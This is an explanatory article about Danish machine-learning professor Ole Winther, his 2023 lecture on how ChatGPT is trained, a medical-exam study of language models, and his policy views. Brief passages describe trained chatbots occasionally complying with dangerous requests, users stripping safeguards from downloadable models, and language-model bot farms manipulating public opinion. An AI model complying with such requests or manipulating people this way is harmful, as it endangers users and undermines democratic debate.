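# Ole Winther on ChatGPT and the abilities of large language models

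## Who is Ole Winther, and how did he explain ChatGPT to the Danish public?

Ole Winther (born 1967) is a Danish professor of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data. He holds professorships at the University of Copenhagen and the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), and he co-founded two companies that build search engines. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has explained the technology to the Danish public. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In his best-documented explanation, a lecture from April 2023, he described how such a model produces text and then how people teach it which answers to give.

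Winther trained as a physicist. His University of Copenhagen profile lists a master's degree in physics in 1994 and a doctorate in 1998, followed by a postdoctoral stay in Lund and, from 2000, a series of posts at DTU. Many physicists worked on artificial neural networks in the early 1990s. In *Back to the roots part I*, a May 2026 post on the website of Raffle, one of his companies, Winther recalls writing his first network on his friend Bjørn's expensive computer. He rented a room in Bjørn's flat, so he could check on the training next door.

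The field then stalled, and Winther moved to other statistical methods, as most machine learning researchers did. When neural networks revived in 2012, he was reluctant to return until a group of talented students brought him back. "They had let me down once," he writes of neural networks in Raffle's *Back to the roots part II*.

Much of his research applies these methods to biology. On his website, Winther lists programs such as SignalP and DeepLoc, which use a protein's sequence to predict properties such as where in the cell it ends up. He also works on text, and one of his studies examines how language models handle medical questions.

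The companies grew out of the work on text and search. FindZebra, a DTU spin-out from 2014, is a search engine for rare diseases, and Winther is its chief technology officer. Raffle, also written raffle.ai, dates from 2018. According to Raffle, its co-founders are Suzanne Lauritzen and Winther, and its customers include the energy company E.on and the software firm Visma. It sells search and chat tools that index a customer's own documents, find the passages that fit a question, and use a language model to write a short answer from them.

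Winther is Raffle's chief research officer, so he has a commercial interest in the technology he explains. Raffle can gain both from enthusiasm about language models and from worry about their reliability. Its *Choosing in the Age of Ubiquitous Generative AI* (February 2026) says that machine-learning search was hard to sell until the "ChatGPT moment" of November 2022, then argues that a chatbot needs good search behind it to avoid making things up. Winther's own *AI Adoption and Productivity Gains* (March 2026) starts from a study of more than 12,000 European firms, in which larger firms gained most from AI, and ends by presenting Raffle's products as the remedy for smaller ones. His commercial interest matters little for his account of how a language model works, which is textbook material, but it matters more when he judges how useful the models are.

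### What he has said in public, and where

Winther was explaining AI to general audiences before ChatGPT existed. In DTU's March interview *Should we fear AI?* (2018), he attributed the field's rapid progress mainly to computers that had become fast enough to run models more than 25 years old. In August 2021 he gave a talk in Danish on language models such as Google's BERT, and Raffle published the video as *A look under the AI hood* (2022).

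Most of Winther's outreach after ChatGPT's release took place in 2023. On 12 April he lectured at a conference held by lex.dk, Denmark's national encyclopedia. His university profile lists three podcasts for that year, "24 questions for the professor, Radio 4 and KPMG". It also names him as a contributor to lex.dk, but gives no titles or dates for his contributions. The newspaper Weekendavisen produces the first podcast, according to DARK (2021), an astrophysics centre in Copenhagen, one of whose researchers was a guest. Raffle's *Breakfast with generative AI* (2023), a video from a customer event that September, includes a speech that the company describes as a keynote from its founders, without naming a speaker.

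On 15 June 2023 the newspaper Politiken printed *Create a public alternative to the tech giants* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), which Winther signed with four other professors. The University of Copenhagen has put an English text online. Because it is a joint article, it presents views Winther endorsed, but not necessarily in his own words. It is easy to confuse with a Politiken article of 10 May, *Can you date more than one chatbot at a time?* (Adler-Nissen, Søgaard and colleagues, 2023), which has the same authors except Winther.

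The later material is open text. DTU Compute's *Chinese language model excites DTU's AI researchers* (2025) is a short January interview about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The March, May and June 2026 posts on Raffle's site carry Winther's name, and two are plainly autobiographical. These posts are the closest thing to his unedited words, but they date from three years after the lecture and deal with his career and the uses of AI. The main source for his explanation of how ChatGPT works is a text written by other people.

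### The lecture of 12 April 2023

That text is a chapter of about two pages in *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023) ("Knowledge search, education and research"), the white paper that the encyclopedia lex.dk published in May after its conference. Winther spoke first at the conference, under the heading "AI for dummies". Writing to the Danish parliament's digitalisation committee on the organisers' behalf, Mølgaard (2023) reported that more than 300 people attended in person and more than 14,000 had since watched all or part of the event on YouTube. The organisers gave the white paper to the committee, and it is publicly available on parliament's website.

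The chapter is a summary of Ole Winther's talk, probably written by lex.dk's editors rather than by Winther. The table of contents labels it "main points from Ole Winther's talk", and the encyclopedia's editor-in-chief, Erik Henz Kjeldsen, edited the volume. When Lex repeated the exercise in 2024, it stated that its editors, not the speakers, had written the summaries and that the encyclopedia alone was responsible for them. The 2023 volume has no such notice, but its chapters have the same form. Small slips also suggest that an editor wrote the text. For example, the chapter's title refers to a chatbot called "Bart", presumably Google's Bard, which is not a mistake one expects from a professor of machine learning. The foreword refers readers to the recordings on mere.lex.dk for Winther's actual words.

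Kjeldsen was not a neutral reporter either, since he gave his own talk at the conference on the need for trustworthy knowledge in an age of chatbots, and offered the encyclopedia's 230,000 articles by Danish researchers as part of the answer. His introduction credits Winther with calling machine-written text "just language", but the chapter on the lecture does not. That chapter closes with three recommendations under Winther's name. It mentions his two professorships but not Raffle, although the volume mentions the businesses of two other speakers, Rose Luckin and Camilla Mehlsen.

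### From GPT-2 to a model that will answer anything

Lex.dk's summary begins in 2019, when OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text from its opening. Specialists were impressed and somewhat puzzled that the model could "remember" the context over a longer stretch of text. The editors' quotation marks are apt, because a model of this kind doesn't keep a separate record of the text. It processes the preceding text again, up to a fixed limit, each time it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a story names its heroine in the first line, the model can use the name correctly a page later because that line is still part of its input.

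The summary then describes OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and its drawing of a baby panda in a tutu with a lightsaber, before returning to text and the name GPT, which stands for "Generative Pre-trained Transformer". "Generative" means that the model produces new text, and "pre-trained" refers to the first phase of its training. The summary doesn't explain "Transformer", which is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give each of the other tokens in view, which makes long contexts usable.

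According to the summary, a neural network consists of processing units connected in an architecture inspired by the brain. Each unit is a small calculation, not a physical processor. It multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on the result. A large model has billions of these weights, and training means finding good values for them.

Pretraining does this with text, mostly from the internet. The model sees the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A small example shows the arithmetic; all the numbers in it are invented. Take the Danish opening *For at komme ind i naboens hus skal du bruge en ...* ("To get into the neighbour's house you need a ..."), and suppose that only three continuations are possible:

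- *dirk* (lock pick), probability 0.50
- *nøgle* (key), probability 0.30
- *tilladelse* (permission), probability 0.20

Suppose the passage in the training data continues with *nøgle*. The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Back-propagation, the algorithm Winther programmed on Bjørn's computer, calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty, and the training program shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. If the probability of *nøgle* rises to 0.32, the penalty falls to 1.14. Repeated over an enormous number of passages, these corrections give the model the grammar of Danish and a lot of information about which things people tend to write about together.

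To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With the invented numbers, about half of the attempts would produce text recommending a lock pick.

The penalty depends only on the next token in the training text, not on whether a sentence is true, kind or legal. In the lecture's most memorable examples, as lex.dk summarises them, the model may explain how to build a bomb or commit the perfect murder, because after the first phase it has learned the structure of language but not which answers are desirable. The internet contains such explanations, if only in crime novels, and a request for one makes a continuation of that kind probable. The lex.dk editors add that the model cannot judge whether what it writes is true, and they describe each answer as just "a probable linguistic construction".

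### The beating

So there is a second phase, in which the company hires a large number of people to assess the model's answers, give feedback and instructions on which are good and bad, and rank them. The company then uses the ranking to train the model towards the right behaviour. The summary doesn't explain how this training works. Usually, a second neural network learns from the rankings to give higher scores to answers people prefer. The training program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from what it learned in pretraining.

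In the textbook version of this method, with the brake at a standard setting, the ideal result comes from multiplying the old probability of each answer by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1. In this example, each of the three Danish tokens stands for the whole answer it begins, since people rank answers and not single words. The hired raters are assumed to put permission first, the key second and the lock pick last. The scores, like the probabilities, are invented.

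| Continuation | After pretraining | Human rank | Score | Old probability × *e* to the score | After ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dirk* (lock pick) | 0.50 | 3 | −1 | 0.184 | 0.18 |
| *nøgle* (key) | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.29 |
| *tilladelse* (permission) | 0.20 | 1 | +1 | 0.544 | 0.53 |

The answer that was least likely is now the most likely. But the lock pick still comes up about one time in six, because this kind of training shifts probabilities without deleting what the model learned earlier. A harsher score of −5 would lower that to about 0.4 per cent. With many millions of users, even such a small probability is one reason a chatbot that normally refuses a dangerous request occasionally complies.

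In the chapter's blunter description, GPT *får tæsk* (gets a beating) until it gives the answers that people judge responsible and correct. The phrase appears without quotation marks, so it may be Winther's own or the editors' paraphrase. It is half right as a description of the method. The pressure does come from outside, and nobody persuades the model of anything, but the scores reward as well as punish. In the example, permission wins largely because its own score is high.

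In this phase, an answer counts as correct when the raters judge it to be correct. Raters who know the subject can push the model towards the truth, but those who don't may rank a fluent mistake first, and the training will then make that mistake more likely.

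## Does Winther think language models understand and reason, or only repeat?

A published study that Winther co-wrote between 2022 and 2024 found that language models could often reason their way through medical exam questions, but also often went wrong. His views on whether they understand are available only second-hand, chiefly in lex.dk's summary of his lecture. Much of the public argument about understanding centred on the phrase "stochastic parrot". A search of Winther's articles and interviews found no reply to it, though he may well have given one in a podcast or in the lecture.

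### The parrot argument

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the American linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes their definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. "Stochastic" means random. In their account, the model combines sequences according to probability, without reference to what they mean.

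This rests on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the words and their order, while meaning, for Bender, is the link from the words to something outside language, such as the thing a speaker is talking about and what the speaker wants to get across. Pretraining supplies only form. A model may process "key" next to "door" and "lock" a million times without ever having opened a door, and more sentences only give it more form. Readers, who know about doors, supply the meaning themselves and then credit the model with it. In *ChatGP-why*, the slides for a talk that September, Bender (2023) put "understand" in quotation marks when she applied it to language models.

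In 2020 Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller illustrated the point with a thought experiment about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. Then the other islander meets an angry bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it cannot work out a useful reply.

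The story is persuasive partly because it treats three claims as one. The first, that language models learn by predicting text, is undisputed, although training on human feedback adds another goal. The second, that their words mean nothing to them, is a philosophical claim that no exam score will settle, because the answer depends on what one requires of meaning. The third, that they cannot solve problems they have not met before, can be tested by giving them new problems. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two, or think that a model solves new problems without meaning anything by its answers. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly argues that the critique fails on some readings and holds on others, and that people keep arguing because nobody defined it clearly.

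### "Just language"

The chapter on the lecture clearly supports the claim about prediction. lex.dk's editors call GPT "a statistical model", so they describe its answers as merely probable language. They apply the verb *forstå* (understand) to the model only once, and there it refers to which answers are desirable, not to meaning. The chapter does not discuss whether a model can reason.

Surprisingly, though, it describes the models as creative. The editors say that GPT-2 showed "entirely new forms" of creativity and that the model behind the first DALL-E was creative enough to make up its own reality. This rules out the cruder idea that a model plays back stored text, but it is no argument against Bender, because her parrot can also produce combinations that nobody has written before.

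The harsher statements in the white paper come from Kjeldsen, its editor. He writes in his introduction that machine-written texts look like the work of people but are, "as Ole Winther explained at the conference", *blot sprog* (just language). He goes on to describe them as without reflection, insight, experience or anybody being "home", and says that AI of the ChatGPT kind is not intelligent. Kjeldsen attributes only the words *blot sprog* to Winther, though a hurried reader could take the whole passage for Winther's opinion. The chapter on Winther's lecture contains no verdict on whether the model is intelligent.

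"Just language" could be a short form of Bender's thesis about meaning, or a practical warning that a fluent sentence hasn't necessarily been fact-checked. The practical reading better fits the chapter, where the criticism is that the model can't tell true from false. Speakers at the conference also disagreed about Kjeldsen's "without reflection". According to the summary of his talk, Thore Husfeldt, a computer scientist who spoke on the same day, held that language models already meet the universities' demands for reflection, analysis and creativity.

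The newspaper articles don't show whether Winther thinks language models understand. In the June 2023 article that he signed, Søgaard and colleagues compare GPT-4 to a Swiss army knife that can pass a law exam and draft a divorce contract, but they don't discuss whether it understands. Adler-Nissen and colleagues sound most like Bender when they write that a language model's text is "form, not content", but Winther didn't sign their article, which appeared in May. They also say that large models have abilities that small ones lack, such as making plans.

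Winther's closest response to the 2021 parrot paper is in the medical study, which cites it when warning that language models may amplify social biases, invent facts and break down easily. The study does not discuss the paper's argument about meaning.

### Sitting the medical exam

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) put *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* online in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. They expanded it that December and again in September 2023, then published it in a journal under the same title (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024). Winther helped to conceive and design the work, supervised it and raised money for it. Valentin Liévin wrote the first draft and all four authors edited it. The findings are therefore Winther's own work, unlike lex.dk's summary, though the wording may not be his.

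The team began with two relatives of the first ChatGPT model, both from OpenAI and both with 175 billion adjustable weights. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 with training on human feedback. Codex was a version with extra training on computer code. In 2023 the team added models that anyone could download, among them Llama 2 from Meta. All of them answered multiple-choice questions from three existing collections:

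| Question set | Content | Codex (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) | Human pass mark | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | US medical licensing exam, long case descriptions | 60.2% | 62.5% | 60% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, short questions | 62.7% | 53.6% | 50% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, about a research abstract | 78.2% | – | – | 78% |

The two MedMCQA scores come from different batches of questions. On the batch that Llama 2 answered, Codex scored 59.7 per cent.

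The researchers compared two ways of asking. In the direct version, the prompt ended with "the answer is" and the model supplied a letter. In the chain-of-thought version, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning, then gave a letter in response to a second prompt. Writing out the steps might help because each one becomes part of the model's input for the next.

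Asking InstructGPT to write out its reasoning steps didn't help. Across five wordings of the instruction, the average score on the US exam was 46.1 per cent, against 46.0 for the direct question. The score fell from 44.0 to 40.4 on the Indian questions and from 73.2 to 59.9 on the research abstracts. Telling the model to think "like a medical expert" made no significant difference either. If the thinking happens in the written steps, it is unclear why the model did as well or better without them here.

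Codex got its passing scores with a method that took more computation. The researchers put five worked examples into the prompt, had the model answer each question 100 times with some randomness, and chose the most frequent answer. They used the share of attempts that ended in a given answer as its probability. For example, if 58 of the 100 attempts ended in B, B would have a probability of 0.58. Codex passed the US exam by only 0.2 percentage points, which is two or three questions out of about 1,300. Liévin and colleagues also count PubMedQA as a pass, but the 78 per cent they compare it with is an expert score, and they list no pass mark for that set.

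Size mattered a great deal. With no worked examples, a small version of GPT-3 got at most 27.9 per cent on the US licensing exam, where blind guessing gives 25. The largest version without human feedback reached 40.2, and Codex 52.9. All these models started from next-token prediction, yet their scores ranged from near chance to about half right, so knowing that a model learned by prediction is very little help in judging how well it will do.

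### What the doctor found in the reasoning

A score can't show how a model reached its answers, so one of the authors, Christoffer Egeberg Hother of Copenhagen University Hospital, read 50 of the written chains. He looked for both sound and faulty reasoning, recall of medical knowledge and comprehension of the question. He found at least one correct reasoning step in 35 of the chains and at least one incorrect step in 31, so at least 16 contained both.

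Most of the chains (34) led to the wrong answer. Hother found a reasoning error in 29 of these and missing or mistaken knowledge in 25. In nearly half of the 34, the model never narrowed the options down to one. The 16 chains that led to the right answer had far fewer errors, though two also contained a faulty step.

The authors conclude from this that InstructGPT "can often read, reason and recall expert knowledge". That is fair, but the standard is low, since a single sound step earns a mark even when the chain ends in a wrong answer. Only one person, a co-author, read the chains. They came from InstructGPT, which failed the US exam, not from Codex, which passed it.

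In one published example, a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia has a fever and a low white blood cell count, and his cancer cells carry a particular chromosome abnormality. The question asks which factor most strongly suggests a poor outlook. With one wording of the prompt, the model chose the right answer, the abnormality, and correctly recalled that it goes with a poor prognosis. But it also wrote that children generally do better than adults, then that all the factors pointed to a poor outcome, and it never compared the abnormality with the other factors. With the "medical expert" wording, the same model wrote just as smoothly that children under ten relapse much more often, and wrongly chose the boy's age.

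The option letters also influenced InstructGPT's answers. When asked directly, it chose C and D too often and A too rarely. The researchers saw similar patterns when they shuffled the options, and they suspect that the model fell back on a default letter when it had no answer. Favouring certain letters is the most parrot-like behaviour in the study, because an option's position has no bearing on whether it is medically correct.

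### Does the study contradict the lecture?

Calling GPT a statistical model mostly doesn't conflict with saying that it reasons. The term describes what the training rewards, but leaves open what the network has to compute to earn that reward. If the training text contains sums, a network that memorises them will do well on those sums, but one that has learned a way of adding will also predict the next token correctly in new sums. Training on prediction can reward either, so experiments are needed to find out which one a given model has learned. Winther could therefore describe GPT as a machine for probable text in April 2023 and also stand by a study crediting such machines with reasoning, without contradicting himself.

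The statement on lex.dk that the model has no chance of judging truth partly conflicts with the Codex results. Codex's probabilities were close to well calibrated, so among questions where about 70 of the 100 attempts agreed, for instance, roughly 70 per cent of the answers should be correct. Agreement among the attempts was therefore evidence that an answer was correct, although it was less reliable on the research abstracts. Getting this evidence required asking each question 100 times and counting the answers, and someone who asks ChatGPT a question once sees no such number. Winther and his colleagues did the Codex work in the last months of 2022, before the lecture, so "no chance" is probably a simplification for a general audience, by him or by the editors.

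### The sceptic's case, and 2026

A model could earn the scores in the table from memory, because exam questions circulate on the internet and it may have seen them, with their answers, during pretraining. Researchers call this contamination, and Liévin and colleagues describe it as "a valid concern". Memory certainly played some part, since Hother found correct recall of medical knowledge in 36 of the 50 chains. Recall is a legitimate way to pass a medical exam, but it makes the exam a poor test of reasoning. The concern is still current, and *From Small to Large* (2026), a paper from November that cites Winther's study, examines contamination alongside medical reasoning and model size.

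The leukaemia case gives sceptics their other argument, that a model's plausible chain of steps may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) found a "surprising lack" of studies of how medical models reason, as opposed to how often they are right. One such study, *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (June 2025), compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 with that of medical experts, on the ground that exam scores alone can't justify clinical use.

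The scores are now out of date. GPT-4 reached 86.1 per cent on the US exam questions in 2023, about level with the human experts. In November 2026, *OpenMedEval* reported results for 172 freely available models on 93 sets of medical questions. Models specially trained to write out their reasoning beat general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 percentage points. One of them, with 14 billion weights, averaged 73.1 per cent and outscored a general-purpose model nearly 30 times its size. Writing step by step did not raise InstructGPT's average score in 2022, so much of the 2026 advantage probably comes from the training. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (July 2026) found that models still struggled with cases that need several steps of inference, but the models it names, such as GPT-4o and o3, date from 2024 and 2025.

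Even high scores on public exam questions can't fully rule out memorisation, but solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems can, because the training data contains no solution to recall. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved hundreds of mathematical problems, as Lottrup reported in *Kunstige professorer* (2026). Proofs also answer the objection that models produce plausible but false reasoning, because the written steps are the result, and a proof with a false step fails. The claim that language models can't reason about new problems is therefore no longer tenable. This doesn't show that InstructGPT was reasoning about the boy with leukaemia in 2022, since today's models have had a great deal of further training. It also neither supports nor refutes Bender's claim about meaning.

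### Two other views from Copenhagen

Researchers in Denmark disagree about how much ability to credit language models with. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen studies how to tell whether the models are reliable. The headline of *ITU-forsker* (2023), the university's June profile of her, gives her message that artificial intelligence needs a "reality check".

Anders Søgaard, who signed both of the Politiken articles, is much more willing to say that models know things. He begins the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"), with the parrot view. Philosophers usually require a theory of the world and a justification before they speak of knowledge, and many think language models have neither. In slides from the same year, Søgaard responds to some critics who hold that understanding a word also requires consciousness,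 or the shared attention of two people looking at the same thing. He argues that these extra requirements don't match what people ordinarily mean by understanding and complicate the concept for no gain.

Even with a bar that low, Søgaard does not think the centrifugal governor on James Watt's steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the engine's speed, understands anything. The governor may contain a model of a sort, he says, but it has no model of the world. On his view, then, the thing to look for in a language model is a world model, and researchers can search the network for one. Bender's argument implies that anything they find there is still form if the network built it from text alone. The article Winther wrote with Søgaard does not commit Winther to either position.

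## How fast did Winther expect the models to improve, and what did he want done?

In his April 2023 lecture, Winther described how far AI had come in four years. lex.dk's summary gives no dates for future developments, and a search of his articles and interviews found only one time span for human-level AI, "a thousand years", from 2018. The summary ends with three recommendations under his name: regulate the internet and social media, remove screens from Denmark's public schools, and use AI to tutor pupils at any hour.

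### From a drawn panda to fake photographs

According to lex.dk, GPT-2 heralded a new era in 2019 and both impressed and puzzled specialists. The first version of the image model DALL-E, from January 2021, produced a panda that was clearly an illustration. By the time of the lecture, the editors write, a model could make pictures that viewers couldn't tell from real photographs. They mention very lifelike ones of Barack Obama and Angela Merkel playing and dancing on a beach. Their other example, an Egyptian wall painting of a couple quarrelling over who takes out the rubbish, is little evidence of photographic realism.

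The editors credit "the language model" with all of this, but the method changed between versions. The first DALL-E worked like GPT, treating a picture as a row of tokens and predicting them one after another. Its 2022 successor used diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from pictures, then makes a new one by starting from noise and removing it in steps, guided by the text. Part of the leap to photographic realism therefore came from a new technique, and it is hard to predict from earlier progress when the next one will arrive.

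The examples show that the models improved a great deal between 2019 and 2023. They don't show whether the improvement was speeding up, because they give no common measure for improvements in text and pictures. Winther comes closest to a forecast in his first recommendation, where he says that people can and will use "stronger AI" for manipulation. He assumes that stronger AI is coming, but doesn't say when or how strong it will be.

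### What he expected in 2018

Winther had been more specific five years earlier, in DTU's March 2018 interview, when he called it a misconception that AI would soon match human intelligence. "Maybe one day we'll see it. In a thousand years," he said. He may have meant this figuratively, but as an estimate it looks too long now that AI solves mathematical problems that researchers had left open.

He also rejected the view, which he attributed to Elon Musk among others, that technology was developing exponentially and more or less out of control. He argued that the recent progress came mainly from running old models on faster computers. This is a weak argument against exponential progress, because computing power had itself grown roughly exponentially for decades. If old models improved by running on more of it, there was good reason to expect them to go on improving.

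Winther expected mostly narrow AI in the coming years, such as voice and face recognition for phones, because private companies were doing most of the work and wanted to make a profit. OpenAI presented GPT-2 eleven months later, and it turned out that a model could do many tasks by continuing a text, including translating and answering questions.

Winther thought that people who feared becoming superfluous at work underestimated "human creativity in finding something to do". He pointed out that chess players didn't stop playing when a computer beat Garry Kasparov, but studied how it had won. Chess is a favourable example, though, because people play it for pleasure, whereas an employer who can get the same work from a machine has less reason to keep paying a person.

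Winther saw "an element of hysteria" in the debate and didn't think people should fear AI, except in weapons. He warned that within a few years hardware would be light and fast enough for cheap autonomous drones with face recognition, and he wanted an international convention against them like the one on chemical weapons.

### After ChatGPT

His clearest later statement about the future is in DTU Compute's January 2025 interview about DeepSeek's R1. He said language models would "soon" be advanced enough for people to let them loose on social media as bots, which could be dangerous for elections. The tone differs from 2018, when he told readers not to be afraid, but in both interviews he worried about what people would do with AI, not about AI escaping human control.

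Winther also drew a lesson about cost from DeepSeek's R1. Its base model was trained on 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, while GPT-4 had needed nearly ten times as many. He said this challenged the belief that many more data centres were needed, and showed that Europe could take part. The number of chips is a rough measure of the computing used, because it leaves out how fast each chip is and how long it runs. The large companies kept expanding their data centres anyway. When training gets cheaper, a company can keep the savings or spend them on a bigger model.

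The search found no later statement from Winther about when AI might match people, about jobs or about catastrophic risk, and no retraction of his figure of a thousand years. The 2023 podcasts listed on his University of Copenhagen profile may well include such a statement.

In May 2023 Adler-Nissen and other colleagues of Winther's wrote that language models were evolving "at an exponential rate", a description he had rejected in 2018.

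Thomas Bolander, a DTU professor who gave feedback on the EU's AI Act, was confident that AI would keep advancing but careful about predicting when. In DTU's March 2024 interview, he said "I think this is only the beginning" and described development as faster than ever. When the interviewer asked about the next five or ten years, he called the question slightly unfair. He said few people had foreseen ChatGPT ten years earlier, and those who had might also have foreseen things that never happened. He wouldn't say whether household robots would take five, ten or twenty years, because working among people is much harder for a robot than working in a warehouse.

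By September 2025, two other DTU researchers, Søren Hauberg and Jes Frellsen, thought AI research had reached an impasse in its methods. DTU Compute (2025) described the likely successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as improved models but "fundamentally more of the same", and the two researchers saw that sameness as the problem. Test scores kept rising, but a field's products can improve even when it is short of new methods.

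### What one exam can show

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote in subjects from mathematics to classics. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answers are short, and a computer can mark them. In the January 2025 paper, from the same month as Winther's interview about R1, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set.

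Later models have scored much higher, but comparing them with that first result can overstate the improvement. The test's makers tried each question on leading models and kept only those the models failed, so the early scores were bound to be low. Some later scores also come from models with tools, usually web search and code execution, while the models in the 2025 paper answered without them.

Rising scores on such a test can't settle the argument about exponential growth either. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose the best score doubled every seven months, from 8 per cent to 16, 32 and then 64. (The later scores and the seven months are invented.) One more doubling would give 128 per cent, which is impossible. Scores on any test with a maximum have to level off near the top, even if the models keep improving.

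A rise like the one in the example would count against the slow pace Winther implied in 2018. It would also fit what he said in the lecture, where he expected AI to get stronger, but he put this so loosely that a rise to only 20 per cent would fit too. The exam doesn't measure how well a model can manipulate people, which is the use of stronger AI that he warned about.

### A hundred thousand fake profiles

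The first recommendation in lex.dk's list is that society can ensure the technology does good "only" by regulating the rules of the game for the internet and social media. Apart from its examples of fake pictures, the chapter doesn't explain how the manipulation would work. Winther told DTU Compute in 2025 that someone could set up a "bot farm" with 100,000 fake profiles and instruct a language model to express certain opinions while appearing reasonable and well-argued. If people can't see that a bot is writing, they risk being manipulated by the sheer number of fake profiles. He wanted social media companies to develop methods to detect and exclude these profiles, and said that society must demand it.

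Fake profiles are hard to detect for the reason Winther gives. If their text looks human, a platform has to rely on other signs, such as when an account was created, which accounts act together and whether a real person can prove that they run it. Judging by these signs leads to mistakes. Suppose a platform has 5 million real users and Winther's 100,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 1 per cent of the real users. (All the numbers except his are invented.) If the platform removes every flagged account, it will remove 90,000 fake profiles and 50,000 real ones, so more than a third of the removed accounts will belong to real people, and 10,000 fakes will remain. A rule that platforms must remove fake profiles therefore also needs a way for real people to appeal.

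A year after Winther's interview, an article in the journal *Science*, led by Daniel Thilo Schroeder of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Jonas Kunst of the Norwegian business school BI, warned about coordinated swarms of AI bots. According to BI's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), they argue that these swarms have replaced simple bots, and that they infiltrate online communities and adapt their language and tone in real time. This would make detection even harder, because profiles that adapt to their surroundings lack the resemblance that tends to appear among profiles following a single instruction.

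### Screens out, tutors in

The second recommendation is to remove screens from the *folkeskole*, the public school Danish children attend from about six to sixteen, because social media and other temptations break pupils' concentration. The third is to use AI tools in teaching to support individual learning and help pupils "24/7". lex.dk's editors record no further argument from Winther for either recommendation.

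Other speakers at the conference made the case at more length. Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who also runs an education business, said that AI can adapt its help to each pupil's needs and motivate pupils to start and continue their schoolwork. Camilla Mehlsen, a digital media analyst, argued that digital platforms threaten concentration because their makers design them to capture and hold attention.

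The two recommendations seem to conflict, since most AI tutors need a screen. The phrase "24/7" suggests that pupils could work without screens at school and ask the tutor for help at home. But at home social media are just as tempting and no teacher is present, and children without a quiet room or their own computer would get less out of the tutor. The recommendation is also to use AI "in teaching", which sounds more like the classroom.

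Another solution is to keep computers at school but block everything except the tutor. That would address Winther's stated reason, which concerns what pupils do on screens, but the screens would stay. Or the AI tools might be meant for older pupils, as the third recommendation doesn't mention the *folkeskole*. It is unclear from the summary which he meant. Keeping school hours free of screens and using the tutor for homework is probably the interpretation that preserves most of both recommendations.

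Danish politicians have since acted on both subjects, though nothing suggests that the lecture prompted them. On 9 May 2023 the news site Altinget reported that the education minister, Mattias Tesfaye, was setting up an expert group on how to handle ChatGPT. Copenhagen Business School lists the article on its *Media contributions* page. In February 2025 the government said it would ban mobile phones in the *folkeskole* and in after-school clubs, as a commission on young people's wellbeing had recommended. That November it agreed with other parties on an age limit of 15 for some social media, though parents could give permission from age 13. These plans address the distraction Winther described, but a phone ban would not remove school laptops.

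### Do rules for platforms reach the models?

Rules for social media can limit how widely a fake picture or a bot's opinion spreads, but they don't affect what a chatbot tells one person in private, like the bomb recipe in Winther's lecture. They also wouldn't cover the drones he warned about in 2018. So "only" is too strong if the aim is to make the technology beneficial in general, though it makes more sense if he was thinking of manipulation.

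lex.dk's editor, Kjeldsen, went further in his introduction to the white paper. His summary of the experts' advice calls for regulating both the dominance of the tech giants and the use of AI, and compares new technology with medicine, which nobody may sell without approval. He also warned that readers would soon be unable to see where information came from, and wrote that a pause in development would not happen because there was too much competition and money involved. He was right about the pause. These are Kjeldsen's words, and the chapter on Winther's lecture doesn't mention a pause or approval of models.

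The EU has since regulated both platforms and models. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake and automated accounts, which is close to what Winther asked for in 2025. The AI Act of 2024 bans certain harmful forms of manipulation by AI and requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Bolander had said in his interview with DTU that society would probably need both rules and better technology. He compared AI to a car without mirrors, where society can forbid drivers to change lanes or invent the mirror.

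Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. Winther welcomed R1 partly because users could alter it, for example to make it answer questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989, which the Chinese company had blocked. Someone running a bot farm can remove other restrictions in the same way, and the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. But the fake profiles still need accounts on a platform, so this is where Winther's first recommendation is strongest.
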